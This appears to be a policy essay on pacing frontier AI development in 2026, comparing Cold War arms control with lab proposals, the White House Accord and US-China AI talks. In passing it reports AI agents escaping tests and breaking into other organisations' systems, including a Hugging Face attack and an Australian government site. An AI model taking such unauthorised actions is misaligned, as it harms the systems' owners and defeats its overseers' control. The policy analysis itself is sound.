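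Nixon gave up biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same because he thought they were of little use to the United States. Germs act slowly, and the wind can carry them to the wrong people. The United States could already use nuclear weapons to answer any attack. Scientists such as Matthew Meselson of Harvard also warned that American research would show poorer countries how to kill huge numbers of people cheaply. In terms of the payoff tables, the United States did better by stopping, whether or not the Soviet Union stopped too.

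The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and took effect in 1975. It banned countries from developing, making or keeping biological weapons, but did not provide for inspections. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the convention and then greatly expanded its own programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made medicines and vaccines. The programme employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it, and even Meselson found the meat story plausible until he investigated in Sverdlovsk after the Soviet collapse. A senior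 Biopreparat scientist defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. President Boris Yeltsin of Russia admitted its existence in 1992.

Ken Alibek, another senior official who defected, recalled that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon and assumed the Americans had merely hidden their programme better. The United States had really stopped, but without inspections it could not convince people who expected it to cheat.

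Material from defensive research could also be used for attack. In the autumn of 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five Americans. The FBI later concluded that the anthrax came from a US army laboratory that did defensive research, which the Biological Weapons Convention permits.

### What favoured restraint

Several conditions helped the two rivals to hold back, and AI in 2026 meets only some of them.

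| Condition | Nuclear limits | Biological weapons | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both governments fear the danger | Yes, above all after Cuba | Less clearly in Moscow | Growing, but neither has accepted a slowdown |
| Each can check on the other | Yes for silos, no for warheads | No | Better for chips than for software |
| Neither expects to end up weaker | Yes, from the late 1960s | Yes, since both had nuclear weapons | Close in released models, far apart in compute |
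| The technology is worth little outside war | Yes for missiles | Yes for weapons, no for the research | No |
| Governments control the developers | Yes | Yes | Only partly |

Not all of these conditions were necessary. The United States gave up biological weapons without parity in them or any way to check Soviet compliance. But a country is likely to give up a weapon on those terms only when the weapon is of little use to it. Being able to count the other side's weapons mattered much more for the missile treaties, which limited weapons that both militaries valued.

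*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), which its author wrote mainly as a contractor for OpenAI's policy team, supports this reading. For each of three kinds of nuclear agreement, the paper found no known major failures in the strongest widely used system of checks, though weaker earlier systems did have them. It gives cautious grounds for optimism that similar checks could work for AI development that needs a great deal of computing power.

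Even good checks do not force anyone to comply. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) points out that states enforce arms control mainly through reciprocity, where each side complies because the other does. Some treaties collapsed when more countries got the technology and ignored the ban. This is less of a problem for frontier AI while only two countries are near the front, but it would get worse if the necessary chips or methods spread.

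### How far AI resembles a missile

Some scholars reject the comparison with an arms race. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who studies military technology, argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that competition in military AI did not meet the usual definition because spending on it was a small part of defence budgets. He worried more that belief in a race would lead armies to use systems they had not tested properly. Companies have since spent so much on AI that his point about spending looks dated, but most of that money is commercial, so the term "arms race" still fits poorly.

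The missile gap is also an imperfect guide to fears about China, because Americans can test the best Chinese open-weight models but could not examine a Soviet missile. The gap of about three months in released models therefore rests on far better evidence than the estimate of 500 Soviet missiles did. The old mistake is easier to repeat with things outsiders cannot test, such as secret projects or a rival's aims. War on the Rocks notes that American strategists have kept announcing doubtful "gaps" since 1960.

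AI differs from the weapons limited during the Cold War most of all in its commercial value. Few people outside the armed forces lost anything when the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile launchers, but a limit on AI would also restrict products used by hospitals, banks and schools. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* concludes that broad bans on AI are unlikely to succeed for this reason, and that arms control works better where the line between what is allowed and forbidden is clear. A limit on only the largest training runs would give up much less than a ban on AI, though it would still cost the leading companies a great deal if customers always want the newest model.

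Valuable technologies have been slowed before. Katja Grace of AI Impacts listed many in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), including nuclear power, genetically modified food, human cloning and geoengineering. In 1974 leading biologists called for a halt to some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and most laboratories waited until scientists agreed on safety rules the following year. These cases show that a technology can be slowed even when it is profitable. They are weaker evidence that rival countries will hold back, because the cause was usually public opposition or regulation at home, and other countries could go ahead. China, for example, kept building nuclear power stations long after the United States had almost stopped.

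An agreement to limit AI may need the cooperation of private companies that depend less on government than Cold War weapons makers did. Convair lobbied for larger orders of its Atlas missile, but the US government was the missile's only customer and could cancel it at any time. OpenAI and Anthropic sell to millions of customers and can raise money without the government. The US government could still bind them by law, and the Chinese government has even more power over Chinese companies. But private laboratories would also make it easier for a government to hide violations, as a vaccine maker did for the Soviet biological weapons program.

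AI models are more like biological weapons than missiles because they can be copied. The Soviet Union could not have duplicated a Minuteman missile by copying a file, but a stolen or open-weight model works as well as the original on suitable chips, and countries cannot recall it by treaty. Limits therefore have to apply before a model is released, or even before it is trained.

Large data centres, like missile silos, are hard to hide. They take many months to build, use as much electricity as a city and are visible from space. But a photograph of a data centre does not show what its chips are computing, just as a photograph of a silo did not show how many warheads were inside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) stresses that nuclear checks rely on physical measurements that trained experts can confirm, while there is no accepted way to measure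 whether an AI system will behave dangerously. This does not contradict the 2023 paper's optimism, because counting chips is a different task from judging a model. An agreement could limit how much computing power each country uses for training long before anyone could certify that a model is safe.

AI also advances much faster than missiles did. The first Soviet missile complexes that the satellites found took about two years to build, which gave analysts time to notice them. The missile talks lasted 30 months. At its recent pace on Epoch AI's index of 14 points a year, the AI frontier would rise by 35 points in that time, about as much as it rose between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026. If negotiators defined a dangerous model by its abilities at the start of such talks, the definition would be out of date by the end. Limits on chips and data centres would last longer,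 because factories and power stations still take years to build.

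## The 2026 proposals to slow frontier development

In 2026 the most prominent calls to slow AI development came from AI companies and their employees, whereas governments negotiated the Cold War limits on weapons.

### The employees' statement

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading American AI companies published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,171 signatures at first and, as Willison noted, 1,324 a few days later. The signatories wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone could understand or control. They said that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody had the tools to coordinate a slowdown across the frontier. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

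Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* lists Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories. By a count from the first day, about 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed, as had 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's. xAI was the main company missing from the list. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies. Anthropic had already called in June for an option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. OpenAI was vaguer and expected the need to arise "at some point in the future".

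*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes the statement as a request for tools to slow AI down if that ever becomes necessary. That wording made it easy to sign, even for people who think the time has not come. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thought the statement played down the danger. He wrote that experts disagree about whether AI has a 2 to 20 per cent chance of destroying civilization or a chance above 90 per cent, and that a bridge whose engineers disagreed like this would close at once.

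The AI Futures Project, the non-profit forecasting group Lifland writes for, had gone much further earlier that month. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported the group's proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making companies disclose more, and spreading power across more companies and countries.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) said that no company can risk slowing down alone. That description fits a stag hunt equally well, because in both games every player prefers mutual restraint to a mutual race. To tell the two apart, one would have to see whether a company slows down once it is confident that its rivals will, and in July nobody could give a company that confidence.

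### Amodei's three steps

The statement asked for the ability to slow down later, whereas on 12 September Amodei asked for a slower pace now. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he gave two reasons. First, recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its own successors, had made progress much faster since about the summer. Second, the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents had done little damage, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

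Amodei still thinks that slowing AI would have made little sense in 2023, when campaigners first proposed it. The models of the time could not act coherently on their own or deceive people to any significant degree, so safety researchers would have learned little from extra time with them. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study. If he is right, a month of delay would do more for safety now than it would have then. Companies and governments would also give up more by waiting, because the models are now more valuable to them. In early 2025 he had hoped the United States would have a two-year lead before it used any of that lead for caution. He now proposes slowing down with a lead of months.

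Pacing, as he uses the word, does not stop the training of new models. Companies take long enough to align and protect each one, and outsiders confirm that they have done so. His plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators, such as the testing organization METR, roughly the access its own employees have. The evaluators check that the company keeps its commitments, report incidents and examine its training methods as well as its finished models.
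2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, chiefly China, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

Anthropic unilaterally committed to embedded evaluators and had begun working with them by the end of November. Bank regulators already do something similar, sometimes placing supervisors among a bank's employees. Rivals have little reason to trust a promise of restraint that nobody can check. Evaluators could check it, although they do not themselves slow a company down. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint is easier to sustain when competitors quickly see what the others are doing.

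### A gift to China or a plan to contain it

White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development as safety concerns grow* that major developers backed Amodei's call within two days, while policymakers were divided. On the day White's report appeared, Trump posted that whoever wins AI wins. The post fits the worry that led him to call off an executive order in May, which was that American restraint would let China catch up. Someone who shares that worry would see a slowdown as helping China.

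Stan quotes China's commerce ministry, which called the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". The state newspaper Global Times then gathered criticism from three Chinese researchers. Xiang Ligang, a technology industry commentator, pointed out that Amodei admits pacing will eventually need China's cooperation, yet wants to deny China chips, computing power and models. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan of the Shenzhen Institute argued that once people describe AI as deciding national security, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure". His argument may help explain why the ministry treated one executive's personal essay as American policy.

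Xiang's description of the plan is accurate, but from an American point of view, the controls are what would make a slowdown safe. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei again answered worries about China this way in November, supporting three bills to tighten chip controls and arguing that the American advantage was large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

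The controls that might reassure Trump are therefore the part of the plan that Beijing rejects. Dropping them could make China more willing to talk, but would make an American slowdown harder to defend in Washington. Amodei's order of steps partly avoids this problem, because neither embedded evaluators nor common American rules need China's consent.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the term that Trump now prefers for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the six as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The accord asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of controls and audits:

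| Layer | What it should do |
|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, during training and in use, and keep them from hacking other systems |
| An internal checking team | Make sure that the controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems |
| An outside auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work |
| An independent committee of the board | Oversee all of this, receive the auditors' reports and make sure that the company acts on them |

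The passage on hacking followed several incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test and then got into other organizations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own.

The accord has no legal force. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards, but the accord does not limit how fast they build new models or how capable those models can be.

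The signatories disagreed about what the accord had achieved. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as the companies' acceptance of responsibility for safety. OpenAI spent the same day presenting products meant to make AI more capable and independent. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would not sell shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", though it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. In its leaked share prospectus, Anthropic laid out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion and warned of existential risks to humanity.

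Six competing companies, some of them bitter rivals, signed the accord. But audits are relatively easy to agree on, because they place a similar burden on every company and leave the companies' relative positions unchanged. A limit on the pace of development could determine who leads and for how long. The accord is therefore better evidence that the companies can share safety practices than that they would slow down together.

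### Competition law

Companies that wanted to slow down together would also risk breaking the law. Amodei calls some forms of coordination "legally challenging" and says they will need government support. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed the July statement, named antitrust law as a difficulty.

American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict trade. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agreed to hold back their next models for six months, their customers would wait longer for better products and might pay more for the old ones. Good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding among its members. The engineers argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court refused to accept safety as a reason for suppressing competition.

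*Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes that a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities should pause the related work, and that other developers should do the same once they hear of it. All of them would resume when they have adequate safeguards. In a survey of 51 experts that the paper cites, 93 per cent agreed that laboratories should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The version of this scheme in which companies promise each other to pause is the most exposed to antitrust law.

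A company can lawfully delay a model on its own, and all of them can lawfully obey a statute that requires a delay, but they take a legal risk when they promise one another restraint. The regular meetings under the accord are probably safe while they cover testing methods, but would become much riskier if the companies discussed release dates. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), published in September, the sponsors of the three strongest state AI laws urged the companies to coordinate their pace of development, but such a request does not exempt anyone from federal law.

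Congress could remove the obstacle by exempting safety agreements or by setting the limits itself. Neither step would need China's consent. Companies could use an exemption to protect themselves from smaller competitors, so Congress would probably want a public agency to approve each agreement.

### Five principles and a waiting period

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on 30 November. Amodei still calls a halt to AI development both infeasible and undesirable, in part because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He asks for a federal law with five elements:

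1. Companies assess the risks each time they begin to train a new frontier model or to use it internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organizations they license, test frontier models.
3. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without human involvement or understanding.
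5. The government paces the frontier by blocking models that pass certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

The speed limit would be a waiting period. A company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve later models for perhaps 60 to 90 days after training it, and a qualified agency could lengthen the wait. Amodei wants the federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and he wants companies that obey it to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

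Two weeks earlier, Leicht (2026) had complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knew what pacing meant or how a government would enforce it. A waiting period partly answers that complaint, because an evaluator inside the company could find out when its researchers started using a model. Someone would still have to decide which models are significantly more capable and which tasks count as improving the next model. AI companies have used their models for routine programming for years, and Amodei does not propose to ban that.

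Lifland agrees that the government should have the power to block a model for being too dangerous, but he expects constant disputes over its use because nobody can yet measure a model's risk reliably. He would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research, which would slow progress even if nobody could show that a particular model was unsafe.

Anthropic also announced that it had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. It moved the start by at least six weeks, from November to January, to allow time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. As an experiment, the company will also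 wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research to improve capabilities.

### How six weeks becomes two or three days

The AI Futures Project estimated what these measures would do to the arrival of much more powerful AI. Lifland gives the median results, which are very uncertain:

| Measure | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay of one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later |
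| 14-day wait, kept up as AI research speeds up | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 weeks later, and of nearly all office work about 4 weeks later |
| 60- to 90-day wait after every improvement, starting in January 2027 | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 months later, and of nearly all office work 3.5 to 5 months later |

The training delay slows the field so little because Anthropic's other research continues. Its staff and existing models can keep looking for better methods, and the run that starts in January can use whatever they have found since November. The company mainly loses the extra help that the new model would have given its researchers during those six weeks. If, for illustration, the new model would make research 6 per cent faster, getting it 42 days late would set progress back by about 6 per cent of 42 days, or two and a half days.

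A waiting period has more effect because it applies to each new model and delays that model's use in speeding up AI research, so the effect grows as models contribute more to research. But the estimate for the 14-day wait assumes that the policy stays in force throughout the period of rapid acceleration, and Anthropic has promised only an experiment.

Lifland thinks the project's model slightly underestimates the effect of the training delay. The result also measures how much the delay postpones superintelligence, which is not Anthropic's stated purpose. If the six-week delay prevents the theft of the next model, or produces a model that behaves better, it could be well worthwhile even if it barely changes when superintelligence arrives. Outsiders cannot yet tell whether it will do either.

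### What restraint costs a leader

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He put their usual lead over China at no more than 6 to 12 months. At its recent pace, the frontier gains about 1.6 points on Epoch AI's index in six weeks, twice Anthropic's lead over OpenAI in June.

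Six weeks is nearly half of the 93-day gap with China that Raschka measured in early December, or about a quarter of a six-month lead. If the delay sets research back by only two or three days, however, it uses up about 3 per cent of the 93 days. Both calculations can be right, because Anthropic may release its next model up to six weeks late and lose customers to OpenAI while its research falls only a few days behind. The delay would then harm Anthropic's business much more than it would reduce the lead over China. It is therefore weak evidence of whether a company would accept a slowdown that really reduced its lead.

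A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic's delay was just the usual gap between sets of models. Another replied that a false claim on this scale would tempt someone inside the company to expose it. A third pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work, which would set the company back for longer than the delay. Embedded evaluators could settle the question if Anthropic let them publish their findings.

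### Whether others follow

Amodei expects restraint to spread through what he calls a race to the top. When candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates have done so. This may work well for audits or published safety tests, which a competitor can copy at modest cost. It may work less well for a delay, because a competitor that doesn't delay can gain customers in the meantime.

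OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded by proposing limits that all developers would accept, according to *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2 December 2026). The limits would rest partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Developers would promise not to go below a certain perplexity until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Pachocki acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not reflect improvements made after pretraining. Larsen and colleagues consider the idea helpful but worse than other kinds of pacing, partly because companies could manipulate the measure.

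His proposal suggests interest in a joint limit, but it does not match Anthropic's delay. The two companies' positions are consistent with a stag hunt in which each is waiting for enough assurance that the other will cooperate. Companies that wanted credit for caution without giving up much might also take these positions. A few days after Amodei's announcement, it was too early to know whether any competitor would accept a delay of its own.

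In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) proposes a more direct test, in which one leading company would stop its capabilities work, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume if the others did not join. The company could define the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than negotiating a definition with competitors. If it were two months ahead and paused for one, it would still be ahead when it resumed, and it would have learned something about its competitors that it could not have learned from statements.

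It is hard to tell whether competitors have joined a pause. A competitor might announce one while quietly continuing, or slow down for unrelated reasons. Irving concedes that companies seldom act on such ambiguous evidence, so a promise to resume development may be as hard to keep as a promise to stop. An antitrust lawyer could also see a pause that continues only if competitors join as an invitation to make an illegal agreement.

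Even if every American company joined a halt, they could not sustain it for long unless China joined too. By the public measure of the American lead, a three-month halt would erase it if Chinese developers kept their pace. Lifland still thinks the United States should stop first. If negotiations then failed and China seemed determined to race, he thinks the United States should resume as slowly as it could without losing.

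## Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have discussed AI officially since 2023. By early December 2026 they had agreed on some general principles, a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, but not on any measure that would slow AI development in either country.

### From Bletchley to Lima

In November 2023 Britain hosted governments and companies at Bletchley Park for the first international summit on AI safety. The United States, China and 26 other countries signed a declaration that the most capable models could do serious, even catastrophic, harm. They promised to study the risks together but left each country to choose its own policies. On the second day the United States, Britain and several allies, but not China, agreed with leading companies to test new models before release.

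Two weeks later, President Joe Biden and Xi agreed in California that their officials should hold talks on AI. The officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions, and the meeting ended without a joint statement. The two governments later agreed in principle to a second round, but it never took place.

On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was more specific than anything in the Bletchley declaration, but it was also easy to accept because neither country was known to want a machine that could launch missiles by itself. It did not cover AI that warns of an attack, so an officer who launched missiles because an AI system wrongly reported an incoming strike would still be complying with it.

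Trump returned to office two months later. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, China signed the final declaration and the United States refused. Trump and Xi met in South Korea that October, and Fortune (2025) reported that Xi named AI as a possible area of cooperation, along with telecom fraud and infectious diseases.

### Beijing, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, about five weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society says she thinks the model changed Chinese attitudes. Officials in Beijing first dismissed reports of the model's hacking ability as hype or as an excuse to restrict Chinese access. They then began to worry that American companies would build such tools, keep them from China and leave Chinese telephone networks and logistics exposed.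 In Lee's view, this gave China a real reason to want agreed practices on misuse, cyberattacks and communication in a crisis. But Beijing also hopes that AI agents will help it leap ahead, so it is more likely to agree to emergency procedures than to a slowdown.

After the summit, Bessent announced that the two sides would open a direct dialogue on AI safety but gave no details, according to *For Trump in China, a tonal shift yields few results* (2026). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit lists 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in farm exports and new boards for trade and investment, but does not mention AI. A more positive assessment from Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, was that the meeting had helped move AI into a more pragmatic framework for talks.

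Triolo, the critic of export controls, went further in the DigiChina collection and suggested that Washington consider letting China benefit from powerful American models for defensive purposes, such as protecting vital infrastructure. That would give Beijing something it needs, but it would be hard to limit to defence. The two governments have announced nothing since then that goes nearly as far.

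### Washington, September 2026

The two governments next discussed AI at trade talks in the United States, shortly before Xi's state visit. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations. The Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security.

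Attaching AI to the trade talks has an advantage over the Geneva arrangement because the trade negotiators were already in their eighth round and have strong reasons to keep meeting. But a quarrel over tariffs or rare earths could now interrupt the AI talks too.

Trump and Xi met in the Oval Office on 24 September. Hours earlier, Trump had posted that AI would be a big topic but that "I want to leave it exactly where it is". He added that China held the same position and that the Department of Justice was America's guardrail. But according to the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting, quoted by Stan (2026) in *‘Always under human control’*, Xi proposed that the two countries continue their dialogue, prevent misuse together and keep AI under human control. The ministry also quoted Trump as telling Xi that AI "concerns the future of humanity" and that the two countries should cooperate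 more on it. The White House had not published its own account by the next morning.

The two governments then published separate lists of what they had agreed. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the state visit appeared late on 25 September, Washington time, and the Chinese State Council's text followed the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passages on AI from both:

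| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | Super intelligence (SI) | AI |
| The dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed to establish it |
| Its purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| What counts as an incident | Not defined | Not defined |

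According to the White House, both leaders agreed to call AI "super intelligence". The State Council's text does not use the term, and Chinese officials continued to say "AI". The difference is mostly presentational, but it could matter if the channel is ever used, because no incident so far has involved superintelligence in the usual sense, and an official who took the word literally would not report any of them.

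A bigger problem is that it is unclear how serious an incident must be to be reportable, or what a notification would contain, as Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Almost two months later, there was still no public information about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

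China's foreign ministry announced that the summit had also produced a plan for the two militaries to sign a memorandum on communicating in a crisis, as ABC News reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). That could be as useful as the AI channel, since an incident caused by a military AI system would probably reach the armed forces first.

### Trump and Xi on international rules

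Trump and Xi disagree much more about global rules than about talking to each other. Two days before the Oval Office meeting, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would encourage AI and reject any global mechanism to control it. After the summit, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that dialogue with other countries "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The United States has also asked the G20, the group of the largest economies, not to govern AI.

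On 28 September, a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry whether a dialogue between two countries was enough to govern AI worldwide. Guo Jiakun, the ministry's spokesman, answered that China wanted the United Nations to be the main channel but would also keep talking to Washington, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

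China gives up little by supporting a UN process. Most UN members are developing countries that Beijing courts with cheap technology, and a process involving all of them would be slow to set limits on anyone's models. China's support does not commit it to restraint, and it has not offered to cap its own development. Trump's objection to global control is more of an obstacle in principle, but he has not ruled out a deal between the two countries, which would cover nearly every developer near the frontier.

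### Shenzhen, November 2026

On 10 November Bessent told an audience in New York that he expected the two countries to use the dialogue to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping "human judgment firmly in command of this technology". He also wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Comparing test methods would be a change from Bletchley, where China was left out of the agreement on testing. The two countries can do this without revealing how their models work, and a better test for dangerous abilities in a Chinese model makes Americans safer too.

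Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington announced new limits on rented computing power. According to the Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi called for more communication and coordination to guard against security risks from AI and always keep it under human control. Trump called for more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence. The two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole.

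Together with Bessent's speech, this puts both governments on record as supporting more cooperation on AI, continued talks about its risks, and human control as a general aim. Neither had to change anything its companies or armed forces were doing.

The most specific result comes from Bessent alone. In a television interview the day after the summit, he said that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. The Chinese account does not mention this. According to AsiaOne's report of the interview, Bessent first applied the agreement to "any military decisions that SI makes", and then only to major military actions or operations.

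Many warships carry guns that can detect and shoot down an incoming missile automatically, because a sailor would be too slow. A rule requiring human control over any military decision would seem to forbid these guns, while a rule covering only major operations would allow them. The leaders much more likely had the second rule in mind. It would extend the Lima statement from nuclear weapons to other large attacks, but a commander could satisfy it by taking a few seconds to approve a list of targets that an AI system had chosen.

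It is not clear whether the dialogue promised for November took place. EconoTimes still described it as due on 17 November, and by 6 December there was no public sign of a separate meeting. Officials may have met without announcing it, or they may have counted the Shenzhen talks, which Bessent had said would advance the dialogue, as the promised meeting. If no meeting took place, the first deadline in the September agreement passed without a public complaint from either government, which suggests that neither treated it as urgent.

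### What the agreements require

To slow a race, an agreement would need to limit development, let each side check on the other, or penalize a country that broke it. The table compares what the two governments have agreed with these criteria.

| Agreement | Limits development? | Allows checking? | Cost of breaking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley declaration, 2023 | No | No | None stated |
| Human control of nuclear weapons, 2024 | No, only one use of AI | No | None stated |
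| Dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | No | Only of what each side chooses to report | None stated |
| Humans in major military decisions, November 2026 (according to Bessent) | No, only some uses of AI | No | None stated |

The table omits the Geneva and Beijing meetings because they produced no published commitment on AI. The two statements on weapons come closest to passing, since each rules out something a government might one day want to do. But an outsider can hardly tell whether a human or a machine chose a target, and both countries could keep these promises while building more powerful models as fast as they can.

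Bessent made the same point in defence of the military agreement, arguing that it had "nothing to do with competition" and would survive the contest for AI supremacy. In the same interview, he called America's technological lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models being used in cyberattacks. Because the promise does not concern competition, it was probably easier to agree on, but it also does not slow anyone down.

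### What an incident channel can do

A channel for AI incidents could still prevent a serious mistake. In June 2026 an agent made by OpenAI gained unauthorized access to an Australian government website. As an American ally, Australia had little reason to suspect an attack. If the same agent had broken into a Chinese ministry during a crisis over Taiwan, Beijing would have had to decide quickly whether the United States had sent it.

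A message from Washington would help only if an attacker would be less likely to send the same one. Suppose that Chinese officials think at first that there is a 40 per cent chance the intrusion is deliberate. Suppose also that Washington would send a detailed warning in 80 per cent of accidents, but in only 20 per cent of deliberate attacks. These figures are invented. If a warning arrives, the chance that the attack is deliberate falls to

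(0.4 × 0.2) / (0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8) = 14 per cent.

If an attacker would be just as likely to send a warning, however, the figure stays at 40 per cent and the warning is no use as evidence. A useful warning therefore has to include information that a liar would be reluctant to reveal, such as the addresses the agent is working from and a way to shut it down. The two governments should agree in advance on what a warning should contain, because neither will have much time to judge the other's honesty during an incident.

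The channel could also do harm. With the same figures, if Washington sends no warning, the suspected chance of an attack rises from 40 to 73 per cent. But Washington might send none because it does not know about a failure. The agents belong to private companies, and the government can warn Beijing only about failures that the companies have noticed and reported. Beijing has the same problem, above all with open-weight models. A domestic American law requiring companies to report serious incidents quickly would therefore make the channel more reliable.

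Routine exchanges between the two governments may matter more than emergency ones. Officials who exchange small reports every few months learn whom to call, how the other side describes a problem and how long it takes to answer. They also learn how honest the other side is, which could build the trust that both sides need to choose caution in a stag hunt. A general promise to keep AI under human control does little to build that trust, because a government that planned to race would make the same promise. A government would be more persuasive if it promptly reported an embarrassing failure at one of its own leading companies, because a government that cared only about appearances would rather hide it.

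### Early hotline or business as usual

Berkowitz notes that some people compare the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". The first direct link between Washington and Moscow, agreed in 1963, was a teleprinter, and it did not limit any weapons. During the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, the Americans used it to explain why their aircraft were flying near the fighting. In 1971 the two governments promised to notify each other at once of any accidental or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon. It took them eight years to get from the first link to an agreement on what to report, so by that standard an AI channel that is still vague after ten weeks has not failed.

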